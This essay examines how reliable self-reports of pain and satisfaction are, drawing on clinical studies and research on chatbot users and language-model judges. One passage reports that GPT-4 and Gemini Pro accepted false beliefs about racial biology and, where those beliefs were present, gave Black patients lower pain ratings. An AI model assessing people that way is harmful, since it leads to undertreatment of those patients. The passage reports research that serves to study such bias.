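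None of this gives an error rate. The dishes example also depends on Schwitzgebel's wife being right, and questions about the structure of visual experience are stranger than "does it still hurt?". He concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about vivid pain, but thinks mistakes are more likely with mild pain, which people can confuse with an itch or a tingle. If he is right, a nurse whose patient says "severe" has firmer evidence than a chatbot whose user types "I'm not angry any more".

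### When the report and other evidence disagree

Suppose a patient rates her back pain at 8, and neither a scan nor an examination finds anything wrong. On McCaffery's definition, she is in severe pain and the nurse should treat her accordingly.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026), in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, argue that the clinician's view should prevail. They would reserve the word "pain" for experiences associated with *nociception*, which is roughly the nervous system's signalling of damage. In their view, a clinician who finds no sign of nociception should respect the patient's distress and look for another explanation. They point out that respecting a report is different from believing it. They also argue that a definition of pain serves no purpose if any report of pain counts as pain.

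That would be a risky rule for treating people, though it may be a reasonable way to tidy up a scientific term. Raja and colleagues mention that in knee arthritis, the damage visible on a scan often doesn't match the pain patients report. They also cite an expert group's conclusion that brain imaging cannot replace a verbal report. A clinician who trusted a clean scan over the patient's report would probably tell some people in real pain that they had none.

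Even if Schwitzgebel is right that people are often wrong about themselves, observers make plenty of mistakes too. A helper should therefore overrule a person's report only when its own evidence is more accurate.

McCaffery's definition of pain as whatever the patient says it is works poorly when a patient denies pain she seems to have. Suppose she says she is fine but grimaces and can't get out of bed. By that definition she has no pain, and the nurse can stop treating her. The definition protects patients who complain, but it can lead to undertreatment of patients who keep quiet, which it was meant to prevent.

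It is more useful to ask how much a report should change the helper's estimate of whether the person is relieved. In the earlier invented example, "I feel better" was not enough for the nurse to stop, because many unrelieved patients said it too. Real reports can be unreliable in several different ways. The person may not be saying what she believes. She may give another answer an hour later although nothing has changed. She may rate a feeling 6 that someone else would rate 4. Her answer may be a poor predictor of what she will do next.

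### Sincerity, and how asking changes the answer

In a study by Bosdet and colleagues, many London inpatients chose their pain rating to tell the nurse whether they wanted medication. Such motives can raise or lower a score. A patient has a reason to give a high score if she fears losing a drug that works, and a low one if she wants to go home tomorrow.

Politeness and the fear of being a burden mostly lead people to underreport pain. In *Patient-related barriers to management of cancer pain*, Ward and colleagues (1993) gave 270 people with cancer a questionnaire about eight worries that might stop them from reporting pain or taking painkillers, including the belief that "good" patients don't complain. Depending on the worry, between 37% and 85% of patients had it to some degree, and those with more worries tended to be in more pain. The study did not measure how often these worries led someone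 to hide pain, but it suggests that silence is the least reliable sign of comfort among the patients who most need help.

Calling such answers insincere is a little harsh. Someone who says "not too bad, thanks" may be following an ordinary rule of conversation, under which "how are you feeling?" isn't always a request for information. A chatbot user who types "thanks, that helps" may be doing the same.

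The wording of the question also affects what people report. Lorenz, Sherbourne and colleagues (2009), in *How Reliable is Pain as the Fifth Vital Sign?*, give the example of a nurse who asks whether a patient's sore knee is "feeling good" today. This is friendlier than asking for a rating from 0 to 10, but it encourages the patient to say yes.

### Asking the same question twice

Many American health systems had told staff to record pain at every visit as a "fifth vital sign", alongside pulse, blood pressure and the like. Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens to these scores in ordinary care by surveying 528 veterans as they left outpatient clinics in and around Los Angeles. A nurse had already recorded a pain score for nearly all of them. About 45 minutes later, a research assistant asked them the clinic's official pain question again, in the same words.

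The nurse's score matched the patient's own for 55% of patients, was lower for 33%, and was higher for 12%. Nurses recorded some pain in 38% of patients, but 61% told the researchers they had some.

In 92% of cases, patients said the nurse had asked about their pain. The records contained a pain score for about 98% of patients, but 51% of those patients said the nurse had assessed their pain in words, without using the 0 to 10 scale. Presumably the nurse turned a remark such as "a bit sore" into a number. Among patients with pain, scores were more often too low when the nurse hadn't used the scale.

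The 51% figure also comes from self-reports, and some patients may have forgotten the question. Nurses also had little reason to ask for a number when a patient said she had no pain. Even so, the figures in those records would have looked like self-reports to anyone who used them later, when about half may have been the nurses' own translations. Anyone who used them to judge whether a goal was complete would repeat the nurses' errors.

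Changes in the pain itself explain only part of the mismatch. Of the patients who reported pain, 80% said it had stayed the same since they arrived. Even in this group, the two scores differed by more than 1 point for 30% of patients.

Whether that discrepancy is large depends on how much change patients notice and care about. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity measured on an 11-point numerical pain rating scale* (Farrar et al., 2001) pooled ten placebo-controlled trials of pregabalin, with 2,724 chronic pain patients. The patients recorded pain scores in a daily diary and, at the end, said how much better or worse they were overall. A fall of about 2 points, or 30%, corresponded best to patients calling themselves "much improved" or better. Patients who started with higher scores needed a larger fall in points, so a drop from 9 to 7 reflects less improvement than a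 drop from 5 to 3.

Among the veterans who said their pain was unchanged, roughly three in ten had scores that shifted by as much as patients would call a real improvement if a treatment had produced it. A single pair of scores, each collected by a different person, is therefore weak evidence that a treatment has worked. Diaries like those in the pregabalin trials are better evidence because averaging over several days removes much of the noise.

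Researchers who apply the 2-point standard are using one fallible self-report to interpret another. To say she is "much improved", a patient must remember how bad the pain was weeks earlier.

The numeric scale did much better when the researchers used it themselves. Their scores correlated at almost 0.9 with a longer pain questionnaire, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the nurses' scores correlated at a little over 0.6. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because the questionnaire also asked about pain "right now" and patients answered it in the same interview, when they could easily remember the number they had just given. But it still suggests that much of the trouble in the clinics came from how staff asked about pain and recorded the answers, and less from the scale.

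Chatbot users' ratings can shift over time too. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. After they talked with a chatbot about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension asked them to rate the conversation on several five-point scales. When they later opened an email that seemed related, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would change their ratings. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again, after an average of 44 hours.

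Trust was the only dimension with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Participants changed that rating 40 times, and 32 of the changes were downward. One participant had relied on a chatbot's answer to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Relevance ratings changed more often, 54 times, but in both directions.

This is thin evidence for a general decline in trust. With five dimensions tested, one p-value just under 0.05 could easily be chance, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues urge caution. About 69% of the captured use was homework, so the study also provides little evidence about comfort or relief. It does show that people revise a rating when they learn something they couldn't have known at the time. In that case the two ratings differ because the second draws on more evidence, so the difference doesn't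 suggest that the person rates carelessly.

The method may also have caused some of the change. Asking people whether they would now answer differently encourages them to look for a reason. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and so more critical. Developers who want to know how users feel a week later have to ask them, and asking may change how those users respond to the chatbot.

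### Comparing one person's 6 with another's

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports that women at a Toronto hospital rated their pain during colonoscopies at an average of 4.0 out of 10, and men at 3.3. The procedure may hurt women more, or men and women may use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Survey researchers have a partial solution, called *anchoring vignettes*. They ask people to rate themselves and then several imaginary people, whose problems are described in a sentence or two. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings indicate differences in how people use the scale. *Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability in the United States and the Netherlands* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2007) used descriptions of people with problems such as back pain. More Dutch than American respondents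 said that a health problem limited their work, but the Dutch also counted milder problems as limiting. That difference in standards accounted for a significant part of the gap.

The vignette method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to strangers in a vignette. A stoic who thinks other people are entitled to complain but she isn't would violate that assumption. Vignettes can show that two people use a word differently, but they don't let us compare the two people's pain directly.

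Redelmeier and colleagues used another kind of anchor. They asked patients to rate the colonoscopy and also to rank it among other unpleasant events, such as an average visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. The ranking ties the answer to events outside the rating scale, although people's experiences of those events differ too.

How comparable scores need to be depends on how the helper uses them. A nurse who compares a patient's 7 before a dose with her 4 afterwards only needs the patient to use the scale the same way both times. A ward that treats everyone who scores above 4 is comparing patients with one another, so it will give more drugs to those who favour high numbers. A large randomised trial mostly avoids this problem because each group should contain a similar mix of scoring habits, but the comparison fails if the treatment changes how people use the scale. Months of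 talking to a chatbot about one's feelings might do that, much as Carroll and colleagues' systems change the standards people judge them by.

### Memory, and what people do next

Self-reports can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what the numbers mean. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades, with about 700,000 observations, and compared people's single-number ratings of their feelings with what they did later. The worse people felt about a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A single rating predicted these decisions better than a set of economic and social variables combined.

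This pattern would be hard to explain if the ratings were arbitrary, but a pattern across so many people can persist even if each of them uses the scale quite inconsistently. It doesn't show that two people's ratings of 6 are equivalent, or that one user's rating of 6 tonight is a safe basis for ending a conversation.

People's reports can also predict their behaviour well even when they describe the past badly. Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. In a related experiment with short films, the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their overall ratings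 well, and the length of the film added little to the prediction. This is called the *peak-end rule*.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, in which shock waves break up kidney stones. The patients rated their pain throughout the procedure and later judged how much there had been in total. Those judgments tracked how bad the pain was at its worst and during the last three minutes. Patients who had long procedures did not remember them as particularly bad.

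The 2003 trial tested whether a gentler ending would change how patients remembered a colonoscopy. For a randomly chosen half of the 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less so than what came before. Staff opened each patient's assignment envelope only at the final stage, so they couldn't treat the groups differently earlier, and nobody told the patients their group.

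| | Usual ending | Prolonged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain during the procedure (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain and remembered discomfort are too large to put down to chance, but the difference in return rates, over a median of about five years, could be due to chance. It became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found. The adjusted estimate was a 41% increase in the odds of returning. The researchers chose those factors by seeing which ones predicted returning in the same data, so this estimate is suggestive at best.

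The trial doesn't quite show that people will remember more pain as less, though other writers often cite it as proof. The prolonged procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and average pain was no higher, so those patients probably did not suffer more in total. Remembered discomfort also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) and the worst moment (0.44) than with the last three minutes (0.33) or the length of the procedure (0.10).

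These patients were rating "the total discomfort", so an extra ten minutes of pain should have counted towards their ratings. Had they been asked how painful the procedure was, they could reasonably have ignored its length and described how intense the pain got.

Their memories nevertheless predicted who would return better than the ratings they gave during the procedure, none of which was a significant predictor. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the least unpleasant event on the list, 64% came back, compared with 45% of those who ranked it as the worst. Doctors who want patients to attend their next screening should therefore care about what they remember, though staff should still ask how patients feel during the procedure to keep them comfortable.

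A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings collected the next day faces the same choice, but may not notice it. If users remember conversations as patients remember colonoscopies, a warm last message could raise the rating without improving the rest of the conversation. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines for AI that responds to emotion, recommends asking users about their present emotions, if possible in the days or weeks after they use a product. Because recall can be inaccurate, it advises pairing any question about past feelings with one about present feelings. It lists satisfaction with the product among the less direct measures of wellbeing, and gives people's satisfaction with tobacco as an example.

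## Judging another person's state from outside

A person's report of how she feels can be insincere, inconsistent or distorted by memory, so a helper might hope to do better by watching her. It is hard to tell whether that works, because researchers who test how accurately a doctor, a device or a language model judges pain usually take the patient's own report as the correct answer. This makes the test unreliable whenever the report is wrong. If a patient rates her pain 2 because she wants to go home, and a nurse rightly guesses 6, the researchers will count the nurse's guess as an error.

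### Clinicians' estimates

When patients and clinicians rate the same pain, clinicians usually give the lower number. Of 80 studies published between 1990 and 2016, with 20,496 patients in total, 62 found that clinicians underestimated pain, 17 found no difference and one found that they overestimated it. Ten of the 11 larger and better-designed studies found that clinicians underestimated pain.

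The gap tended to be wider for patients in more pain. Some of this would happen even without bias, because people who judge from weak evidence avoid extreme numbers, and so rate a 9 too low and a 1 too high. But then we would expect more than one study to find overestimates.

The average gap can be small even when disagreement is common. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, emergency doctors rated 77 patients' pain at an average of 6.3, while the patients' own average was 7.0. The doctors underestimated pain in 70% of cases, but only 13% of the ratings matched, so the 70% apparently includes differences of a single point. *When race matters* (Staton, Panda and colleagues, 2007) counted only differences of 2 points or more among 463 patients with chronic pain at 12 primary care centres, and found that doctors underestimated pain for 39% of patients and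 overestimated it for 15%. *Nurses’ Assessments Versus Patients’ Self-Assessments of Postoperative Pain* reports a median rating of 3 from nurses and 4 from patients, which was not a significant difference.

A clinician who knows about this tendency could add a point to every estimate. That would improve the average but worsen the estimates for the 15% of patients whose doctors already rated them too high.

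Patients' own ratings may also be unreliable. *Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* cites a comparison of ratings by patients, doctors, nurses and people close to the patient, in which the patient's rating was most often the one that differed from the rest. Either the patients' ratings were unreliable or the observers shared a mistake, which is quite possible when they all rely on the same outward signs. Agreement among observers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

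Observers sometimes notice distress that a patient has not reported. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, doctors rated patients' pain from video. When a patient had reported 0 but a doctor gave a rating of 2 or more, the researchers placed the patient in a separate "vague-pain or suffering" group. The name is suitably cautious, because a frightened or nauseated patient may look much like one in pain. Such a rating is a good reason to ask the patient again, but it can't establish what she feels.

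### Whose pain observers miss

Observers misjudge some patients more than others. In the primary care study, the odds that a doctor underestimated a patient's pain were 1.92 times as high if the patient was Black. Staton and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) gives the rates as 47% for Black patients and 33.5% for others, so doctors were about 1.4 times as likely to underestimate a Black patient's pain.

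Hoffman and colleagues studied why people misjudge others' pain. They gave 222 white medical students and residents two written cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain and recommend treatment. The trainees also judged statements about biological differences, including false ones such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half thought at least one false statement was possibly true. Trainees who believed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who believed fewer showed no bias in treatment but, unexpectedly, rated the Black patient's pain higher.

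The differences in ratings were small, and nobody was actually in pain, so the experiment can't establish which ratings were right. It does show that beliefs about a group can influence what looks like a judgment about one person.

Language models can pick up the same beliefs. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the same cases and told them to answer as a trainee of a given age, sex and year of study. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the human trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Pain ratings did not differ by race overall, but where false beliefs were present, a Black patient was less likely to get a high rating. The researchers found no difference between models and people in this respect. The estimate is very imprecise and both models are long out of date, so the result is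 better read as a reason to test current models than as a finding about them.

Bias also affects whether staff ask for a report. *Pain Assessment Disparities by Race, Ethnicity, and Language in Adult Hospitalized Patients* (Rambachan, Noorulhuda and colleagues, 2023) examined 51,602 stays at a San Francisco hospital. When nurses asked patients about their pain, the odds that they used the hospital's standard numeric scale were 39% lower for patients with limited English than for English speakers, and 26% lower for Asian than for white patients. The odds did not differ between Black and white patients.

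Nurses used a checklist of nonverbal signs of pain more often for patients with limited English. The checklist is meant for people who can't report their pain, but most of these patients could have done so through an interpreter. Rambachan and colleagues suspect that staff called interpreters too rarely. Patients with limited English also received fewer opioids, though the records can't show how much of the difference was undertreatment.

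Asking people about their state doesn't help if nobody acts on the answer. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 4.7 million ambulance records and found that crews were less likely to record a pain score for injured patients from minority groups. Among patients with high recorded scores, Black patients were less likely than white patients to get pain relief.

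### Reading pain from a face

Some people can't report their pain, including many with advanced dementia. PainChek is a phone and tablet app for assessing them. It scans the patient's face for three seconds to detect nine movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The carer then goes through 33 more items about the patient's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present counts as one point, and a total of 0 to 6 means no pain. The carer still makes most of the judgment, since a patient with all nine facial signs and no others would be scored as having only mild pain.

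Because there is no self-report to compare it with, researchers test PainChek against checklists that observers fill in. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, assessed 63 people with dementia on London wards. While patients were at rest, PainChek's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the PAINAD checklist and 0.76 with the Abbey Pain Scale. The same researcher scored each patient on all three, which probably raised the agreement.

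Sampson and colleagues conclude that the PainChek app is valid and reliable, but their data are a reason for caution. At rest, PainChek indicated no pain in 86% of assessments, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%. A high correlation means only that two tools rank patients in a similar order. The tools can still differ on where pain begins, which a carer needs to know when deciding whether to stop treatment.

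In a study in five American nursing homes, separate raters used PainChek and the Abbey pain scale without knowing each other's results. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) report in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* that PainChek agreed with the Abbey scale in about 93% of cases where the scale showed no pain, 69% for mild pain, 75% for moderate and 83% for severe. The result for mild pain missed the target set in advance, according to the maker's summary in *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*.

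Those figures start from the Abbey rating, but a carer using PainChek has only the app's rating. Mak and colleagues also estimate how often the Abbey scale agreed with a given PainChek result. For "no pain" results, agreement was 75.5%, so about a quarter of them went with some pain on the Abbey scale. For "severe" results, agreement was 38%, though there were few such cases.

The disagreements between PainChek and the Abbey scale don't show which tool was right. PainChek gave more consistent scores when raters repeated an assessment (0.73 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect), so some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the Abbey scores. But even PainChek put the patient in the same category only two thirds of the time. A tool can also be consistently wrong, for instance if it always misses pain in people whose faces show little.

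*Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* cites evidence that Chinese observers expect a more intense expression than Westerners do before they see pain in a face, perhaps because people around them show pain openly only when it is unbearable. If people differ in how much pain they show, an observer who applies one threshold to everyone will misjudge some of them.

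The US regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared the PainChek app for nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia who can't speak for themselves. It requires the maker to state that the app is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The risks it lists include falsely high scores that lead to inappropriate treatment and falsely low scores that leave pain untreated.

### Nerve signals and control loops

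Patients under general anaesthetic can neither speak nor grimace. Nociception monitors combine signs such as pulse and sweating into a score for how strongly the body is reacting to surgery. In *Nociception-guided versus Standard Care during Remifentanil–Propofol Anesthesia*, Meijer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 80 patients to have their opioid dose guided by a monitor or by the anaesthetist's usual judgment. The monitor-guided group received about 30% less of the drug. However, an unconscious patient's stress response is not pain, so staff still have to ask patients whether they hurt when they wake.

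Some implanted devices also adjust the treatment themselves. Spinal cord stimulators treat chronic back and leg pain with small electrical pulses from electrodes beside the spinal cord. An ordinary stimulator delivers a fixed current, but the cord shifts slightly when the patient bends, coughs or lies down, so the same current may excite too many nerve fibres at one moment and too few at the next.

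A closed-loop stimulator corrects for this after every pulse. The nerve fibres that fire produce a tiny voltage, which spare electrodes on the implant record within milliseconds. The device compares the size of this response with a target, then raises the current if the response is too small or lowers it if the response is too large. A clinician chooses the target beforehand, based on what the patient says is comfortable and helpful.

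The Evoke trial, which the device's maker funded, randomly assigned 134 patients to have the same implant with the loop switched on or off. After a year, 83% of those with the loop on and 61% of the others reported that their pain had at least halved. After three years the figures were 78% and 49%.

This is good evidence that the loop helps, but the signal it follows measures how strongly the treatment is reaching the nerves, not how much pain the patient feels. If a patient's pain got worse for some other reason while her nerves kept responding as before, the device would change nothing. The device's target and the trial's measure of success both came from patients' own reports.

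Brain recordings might come closer. For *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in four people with chronic pain, who rated their pain several times a day for months. The researchers trained models to distinguish each person's worse periods from the better ones from brain activity alone. A stimulator could respond to such a signal even while the patient is asleep and can't report her pain. But the models were trained on her ratings, so if she habitually understated her pain, their predictions would understate it too.

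### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Most messages that users send to a chatbot don't say how satisfied they are. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified users' reactions at 238,636 points in real chatbot conversations, it labeled 14% as criticism, 1.3% as praise and the rest as neutral, such as follow-up questions. The paper notes that a user who finds an answer incomplete may rephrase her request without complaining.

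A model can partly infer what a user felt from the transcript of an emotional conversation. In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk with chatbots about a personal problem and then rate the conversation, including how much it had improved their mood. Four language models, including one that had served as a chatbot, then predicted the ratings for 183 conversations. When the models saw only the transcript, their predictions of mood improvement correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.27–0.43. Adding a profile of the user raised the range to 0.46–0.54. When the models also saw another model's account of the user's thoughts and feelings during the conversation, the range was 0.48–0.61.

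Much of the improvement thus came from the profiles, which drew on questionnaires the users had filled in, so the models judged people better partly because those people had told them more. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the ratings.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' comments contain information that models can't supply for themselves. They used answers that real users had criticised, and answers in which they had inserted a flaw and had a model write the feedback. A model revised each answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

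| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted flaws, Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback improved the answers in every row, but the judge often failed to prefer the improved answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favored changes of style. They also found that a model judges less accurately on problems it couldn't fix without help, which makes sense, since someone who doesn't notice a mistake won't notice its correction either.

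When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the inserted flaw, it chose the original at least 96% of the time, so "can not detect" is too strong. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so 34% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The results for real complaints are the least reliable, because a model decided which answers were fixed. Its verdicts agreed well with a human check for the inserted flaws (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly for the real complaints (0.24).

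The experiment was about mistakes, such as a database command that deletes every user instead of the inactive ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that reflected one person's preferences, like a request that a recipe be vegan. That was sensible for their purpose, but satisfaction depends heavily on such preferences, and a judge who hasn't heard them has even less information.

Naous and colleagues tried to train a better judge by building a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person talking to the chatbot. Before each message, the simulator writes a private thought about the chatbot's last answer and a rating from 1 to 5. It learned to do this from real conversations, but the users had left no thoughts or ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro invented them from the transcripts.

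The most informative test used 909 conversations in which real people had worked with a chatbot on a document or a maths problem and then rated it. Naous and colleagues averaged each simulator's turn-by-turn ratings and correlated the result with the person's single rating. They compared their trained simulators with models of the same size that they had only told to act like a user.

| Simulator size (parameters) | All: told to act / trained | Documents: told to act / trained | Maths: told to act / trained |
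|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.244 / 0.384 | 0.073 / 0.273 | 0.378 / 0.440 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 / 0.401 | 0.158 / 0.330 | 0.402 / 0.412 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 / 0.383 | 0.225 / 0.342 | 0.421 / 0.390 |

Training helped most with documents, where success is more a matter of taste. It made no clear difference for maths, and the overall gain for the largest model was not statistically significant. The trained simulators did not improve with size, which may mean that the limit was the invented ratings they learned from rather than their own ability.

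The people in this test gave one rating per conversation, so the test can't show whether the simulator can identify the moment a user became satisfied or fed up. A chatbot deciding when to stop would need that information, along with an accurate estimate of how satisfied the user is. A correlation doesn't measure whether the simulator's ratings are too high or too low overall. A simulator that rated every conversation a full point too high would have the same correlation as one without that error, and a chatbot that relied on it would stop too early.

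## What hospital records show about treating to a pain score

In the 1990s, American pain specialists tried to correct undertreatment by having staff ask every patient to rate their pain as a number. According to the Veterans Health Administration's *Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Toolkit* (2000), 75% of people with advanced cancer had moderate to very severe pain, although doctors already knew how to control most pain. James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued in 1996 that staff took vital signs seriously and would treat pain better if they measured it with the same zeal.

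The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, adopted the idea in 1999. California Healthline's *VETERANS AFFAIRS* quotes the agency's head, Kenneth Kizer, complaining that medicine was obsessed with diagnosis when the question should be, "Is the person feeling better?" Asked about addiction, he said it hardly mattered in a patient who would die of cancer in two months, and that the science showed such patients did not become addicted.

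That argument is reasonable for a dying patient, because overtreatment does her little harm and undertreatment may spoil the time she has left. But the programme was due to reach all 1,100 of the agency's facilities, and most of their patients are not dying. A 35-year-old veteran with a bad back could suffer from a drug habit for decades.

In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards that included the sentence "Pain is assessed in all patients." In *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, David Baker, writing as a Joint Commission executive, defends the standards and points out that they never required hospitals to treat pain as a vital sign, prescribe opioids or bring anyone's pain score down to zero.

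The Veterans Health Administration also wrote careful guidance. It told staff that a score of 4 or more should lead to a fuller assessment and prompt treatment. But it added that pain with a low score can be intolerable for one person, while a high score may be the best that treatment can achieve for another. Staff were to ask each patient what score they would find acceptable. In a more recent sample of 537 people with chronic pain, described by HCPLive, only 19% of those scoring 4 to 6 called their pain intolerable, compared with 53% of those scoring 7 to 10. About two thirds of the patients scoring 4 or more could therefore tolerate their pain, though some of them may still have wanted treatment.

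### From a score to a dose

A hospital can base doses on pain scores by giving nurses written instructions, usually called a treatment algorithm. Under one hospital's policy, nurses had to respond to any rating of 5 or more by giving more medication or calling the doctor. If a patient gave such a rating at two assessments, the nurses had to ask the doctor about changing the drug.

The University of Florida's *Treatment of Common Analgesic Side Effects* contains a more exact rule, for a pump that delivers an opioid when the patient presses a button. The nurse asks for a pain score at least every four hours. If the score stays above 4, the nurse raises the dose per press by 0.2 mg, and can do so up to three times, four hours apart. If the patient is still in pain after that, the nurse calls in the pain team.

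This rule works well when the score is high because the dose is too low, but badly when the patient is frightened, tends to give high numbers, or has a kind of pain that opioids barely relieve. In those cases an increase doesn't lower the score, so the rule requires another. The Florida instructions limit the harm by requiring the nurse to get help once the increases run out and to check the patient's breathing and drowsiness separately. If the patient becomes too sedated or takes fewer than ten breaths a minute, the nurse stops the pump, whatever the pain score, and injects naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids.

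The best-known evidence that treating to a pain score can go wrong comes from a cancer centre in Florida. In *The Efficacy and Safety of Pain Management Before and After Implementation of Hospital-Wide Pain Management Standards*, Vila and colleagues (2005) compared the centre's records from before and after it introduced a treatment algorithm based on numerical pain ratings. Patients' average satisfaction with their pain treatment rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5, but oversedation reactions to opioids also rose, from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days. Staff had documented a reduced level of consciousness beforehand in 94% of the patients who had such a reaction.

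The rate more than doubled, but from a low base. The increase was one extra reaction for every 7,400 days patients spent in hospital, or about 15 a year in a hospital with 300 occupied beds. Whether a quarter of a point of satisfaction for everyone justifies the extra reactions depends on how bad they were and on what the satisfaction represents. The Ethiopian surveys showed that people can be highly satisfied with their pain treatment while still in considerable pain.

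The 94% is the more useful figure because it means the warning was usually in the notes before the emergency. *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical guide, explains that drowsiness is the sign to watch because patients almost always become drowsy before opioids dangerously slow their breathing, whereas their breathing rate can look normal even when their blood is short of oxygen. A very drowsy patient can still rate her pain at seven when a nurse wakes her, and a nurse who goes by the number alone will increase the dose for someone who has already had too much.

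Drowsiness could still produce many false alarms. Vila and colleagues' figure is based only on patients who had a reaction, so it doesn't show how many others became drowsy and came to no harm. On a cancer ward there may be a great many. A nurse who stopped the opioid every time a patient dozed off would prevent some emergencies but leave other patients in pain.

The study also had no comparison hospital. Staff who had just been trained on pain may have reported more of the reactions they saw, or the centre may have been admitting sicker patients by then. The same doubts apply to the rise in satisfaction, so it would be inconsistent to credit the algorithm for that rise but not hold it responsible for the harm.

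### When nobody acts on the number

Routine pain scoring changed little about how doctors assessed and treated pain at a veterans' outpatient clinic. American Medical News (2006) summarised a review of 300 randomly selected visits from before the "fifth vital sign" rule and 300 from after it. Doctors examined the patient for pain at 26% of visits in both periods. They prescribed a new painkiller at 9% of visits before the rule and 11% after, changed an existing one at 7% before and 4% after, and made a follow-up plan at 10% before and 9% after. None of these differences was statistically significant.

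The researchers also looked at 79 patients who reported a pain score of 4 or more after scoring became routine. At that visit, 52% of them got no new therapy for pain, and the doctor's notes for 22% showed no sign that anyone had paid attention to it.

Some of the 52% probably received adequate care. A patient who came about his blood pressure may have had the same sore knee for ten years and already be taking what helps. He may also have turned down an offer that the doctor didn't record. The 22% are harder to excuse, because a score that doesn't appear in the doctor's notes probably didn't affect the visit.

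The Veterans Health Administration seems to have expected this problem. Its toolkit includes a reply for patients who ask why staff keep asking about their pain and never do anything about it. The reply is that the patient needs to make it clear to the doctor that he is still in pain. This makes the patient responsible again for alerting the doctor, although the score was meant to make sure that doctors noticed.

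Hospital wards could be just as unresponsive. Narasimhaswamy and colleagues (2006) studied a hospital that had trained its nurses and doctors and set rules for assessing, recording and responding to pain. *Pain as the "5th Vital Sign" doesn't seem to help* (2006), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed, reports that the study found no notable differences between patients before and after these changes.

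In another hospital project, better measurement did change what doctors prescribed. Where staff used a more detailed pain scale, 83% of patients with moderate or severe pain had a prescription for painkillers, compared with 66% where staff asked a single question. But pain did not fall, perhaps because doctors did not adjust the doses until they worked, or because patients declined the drugs.

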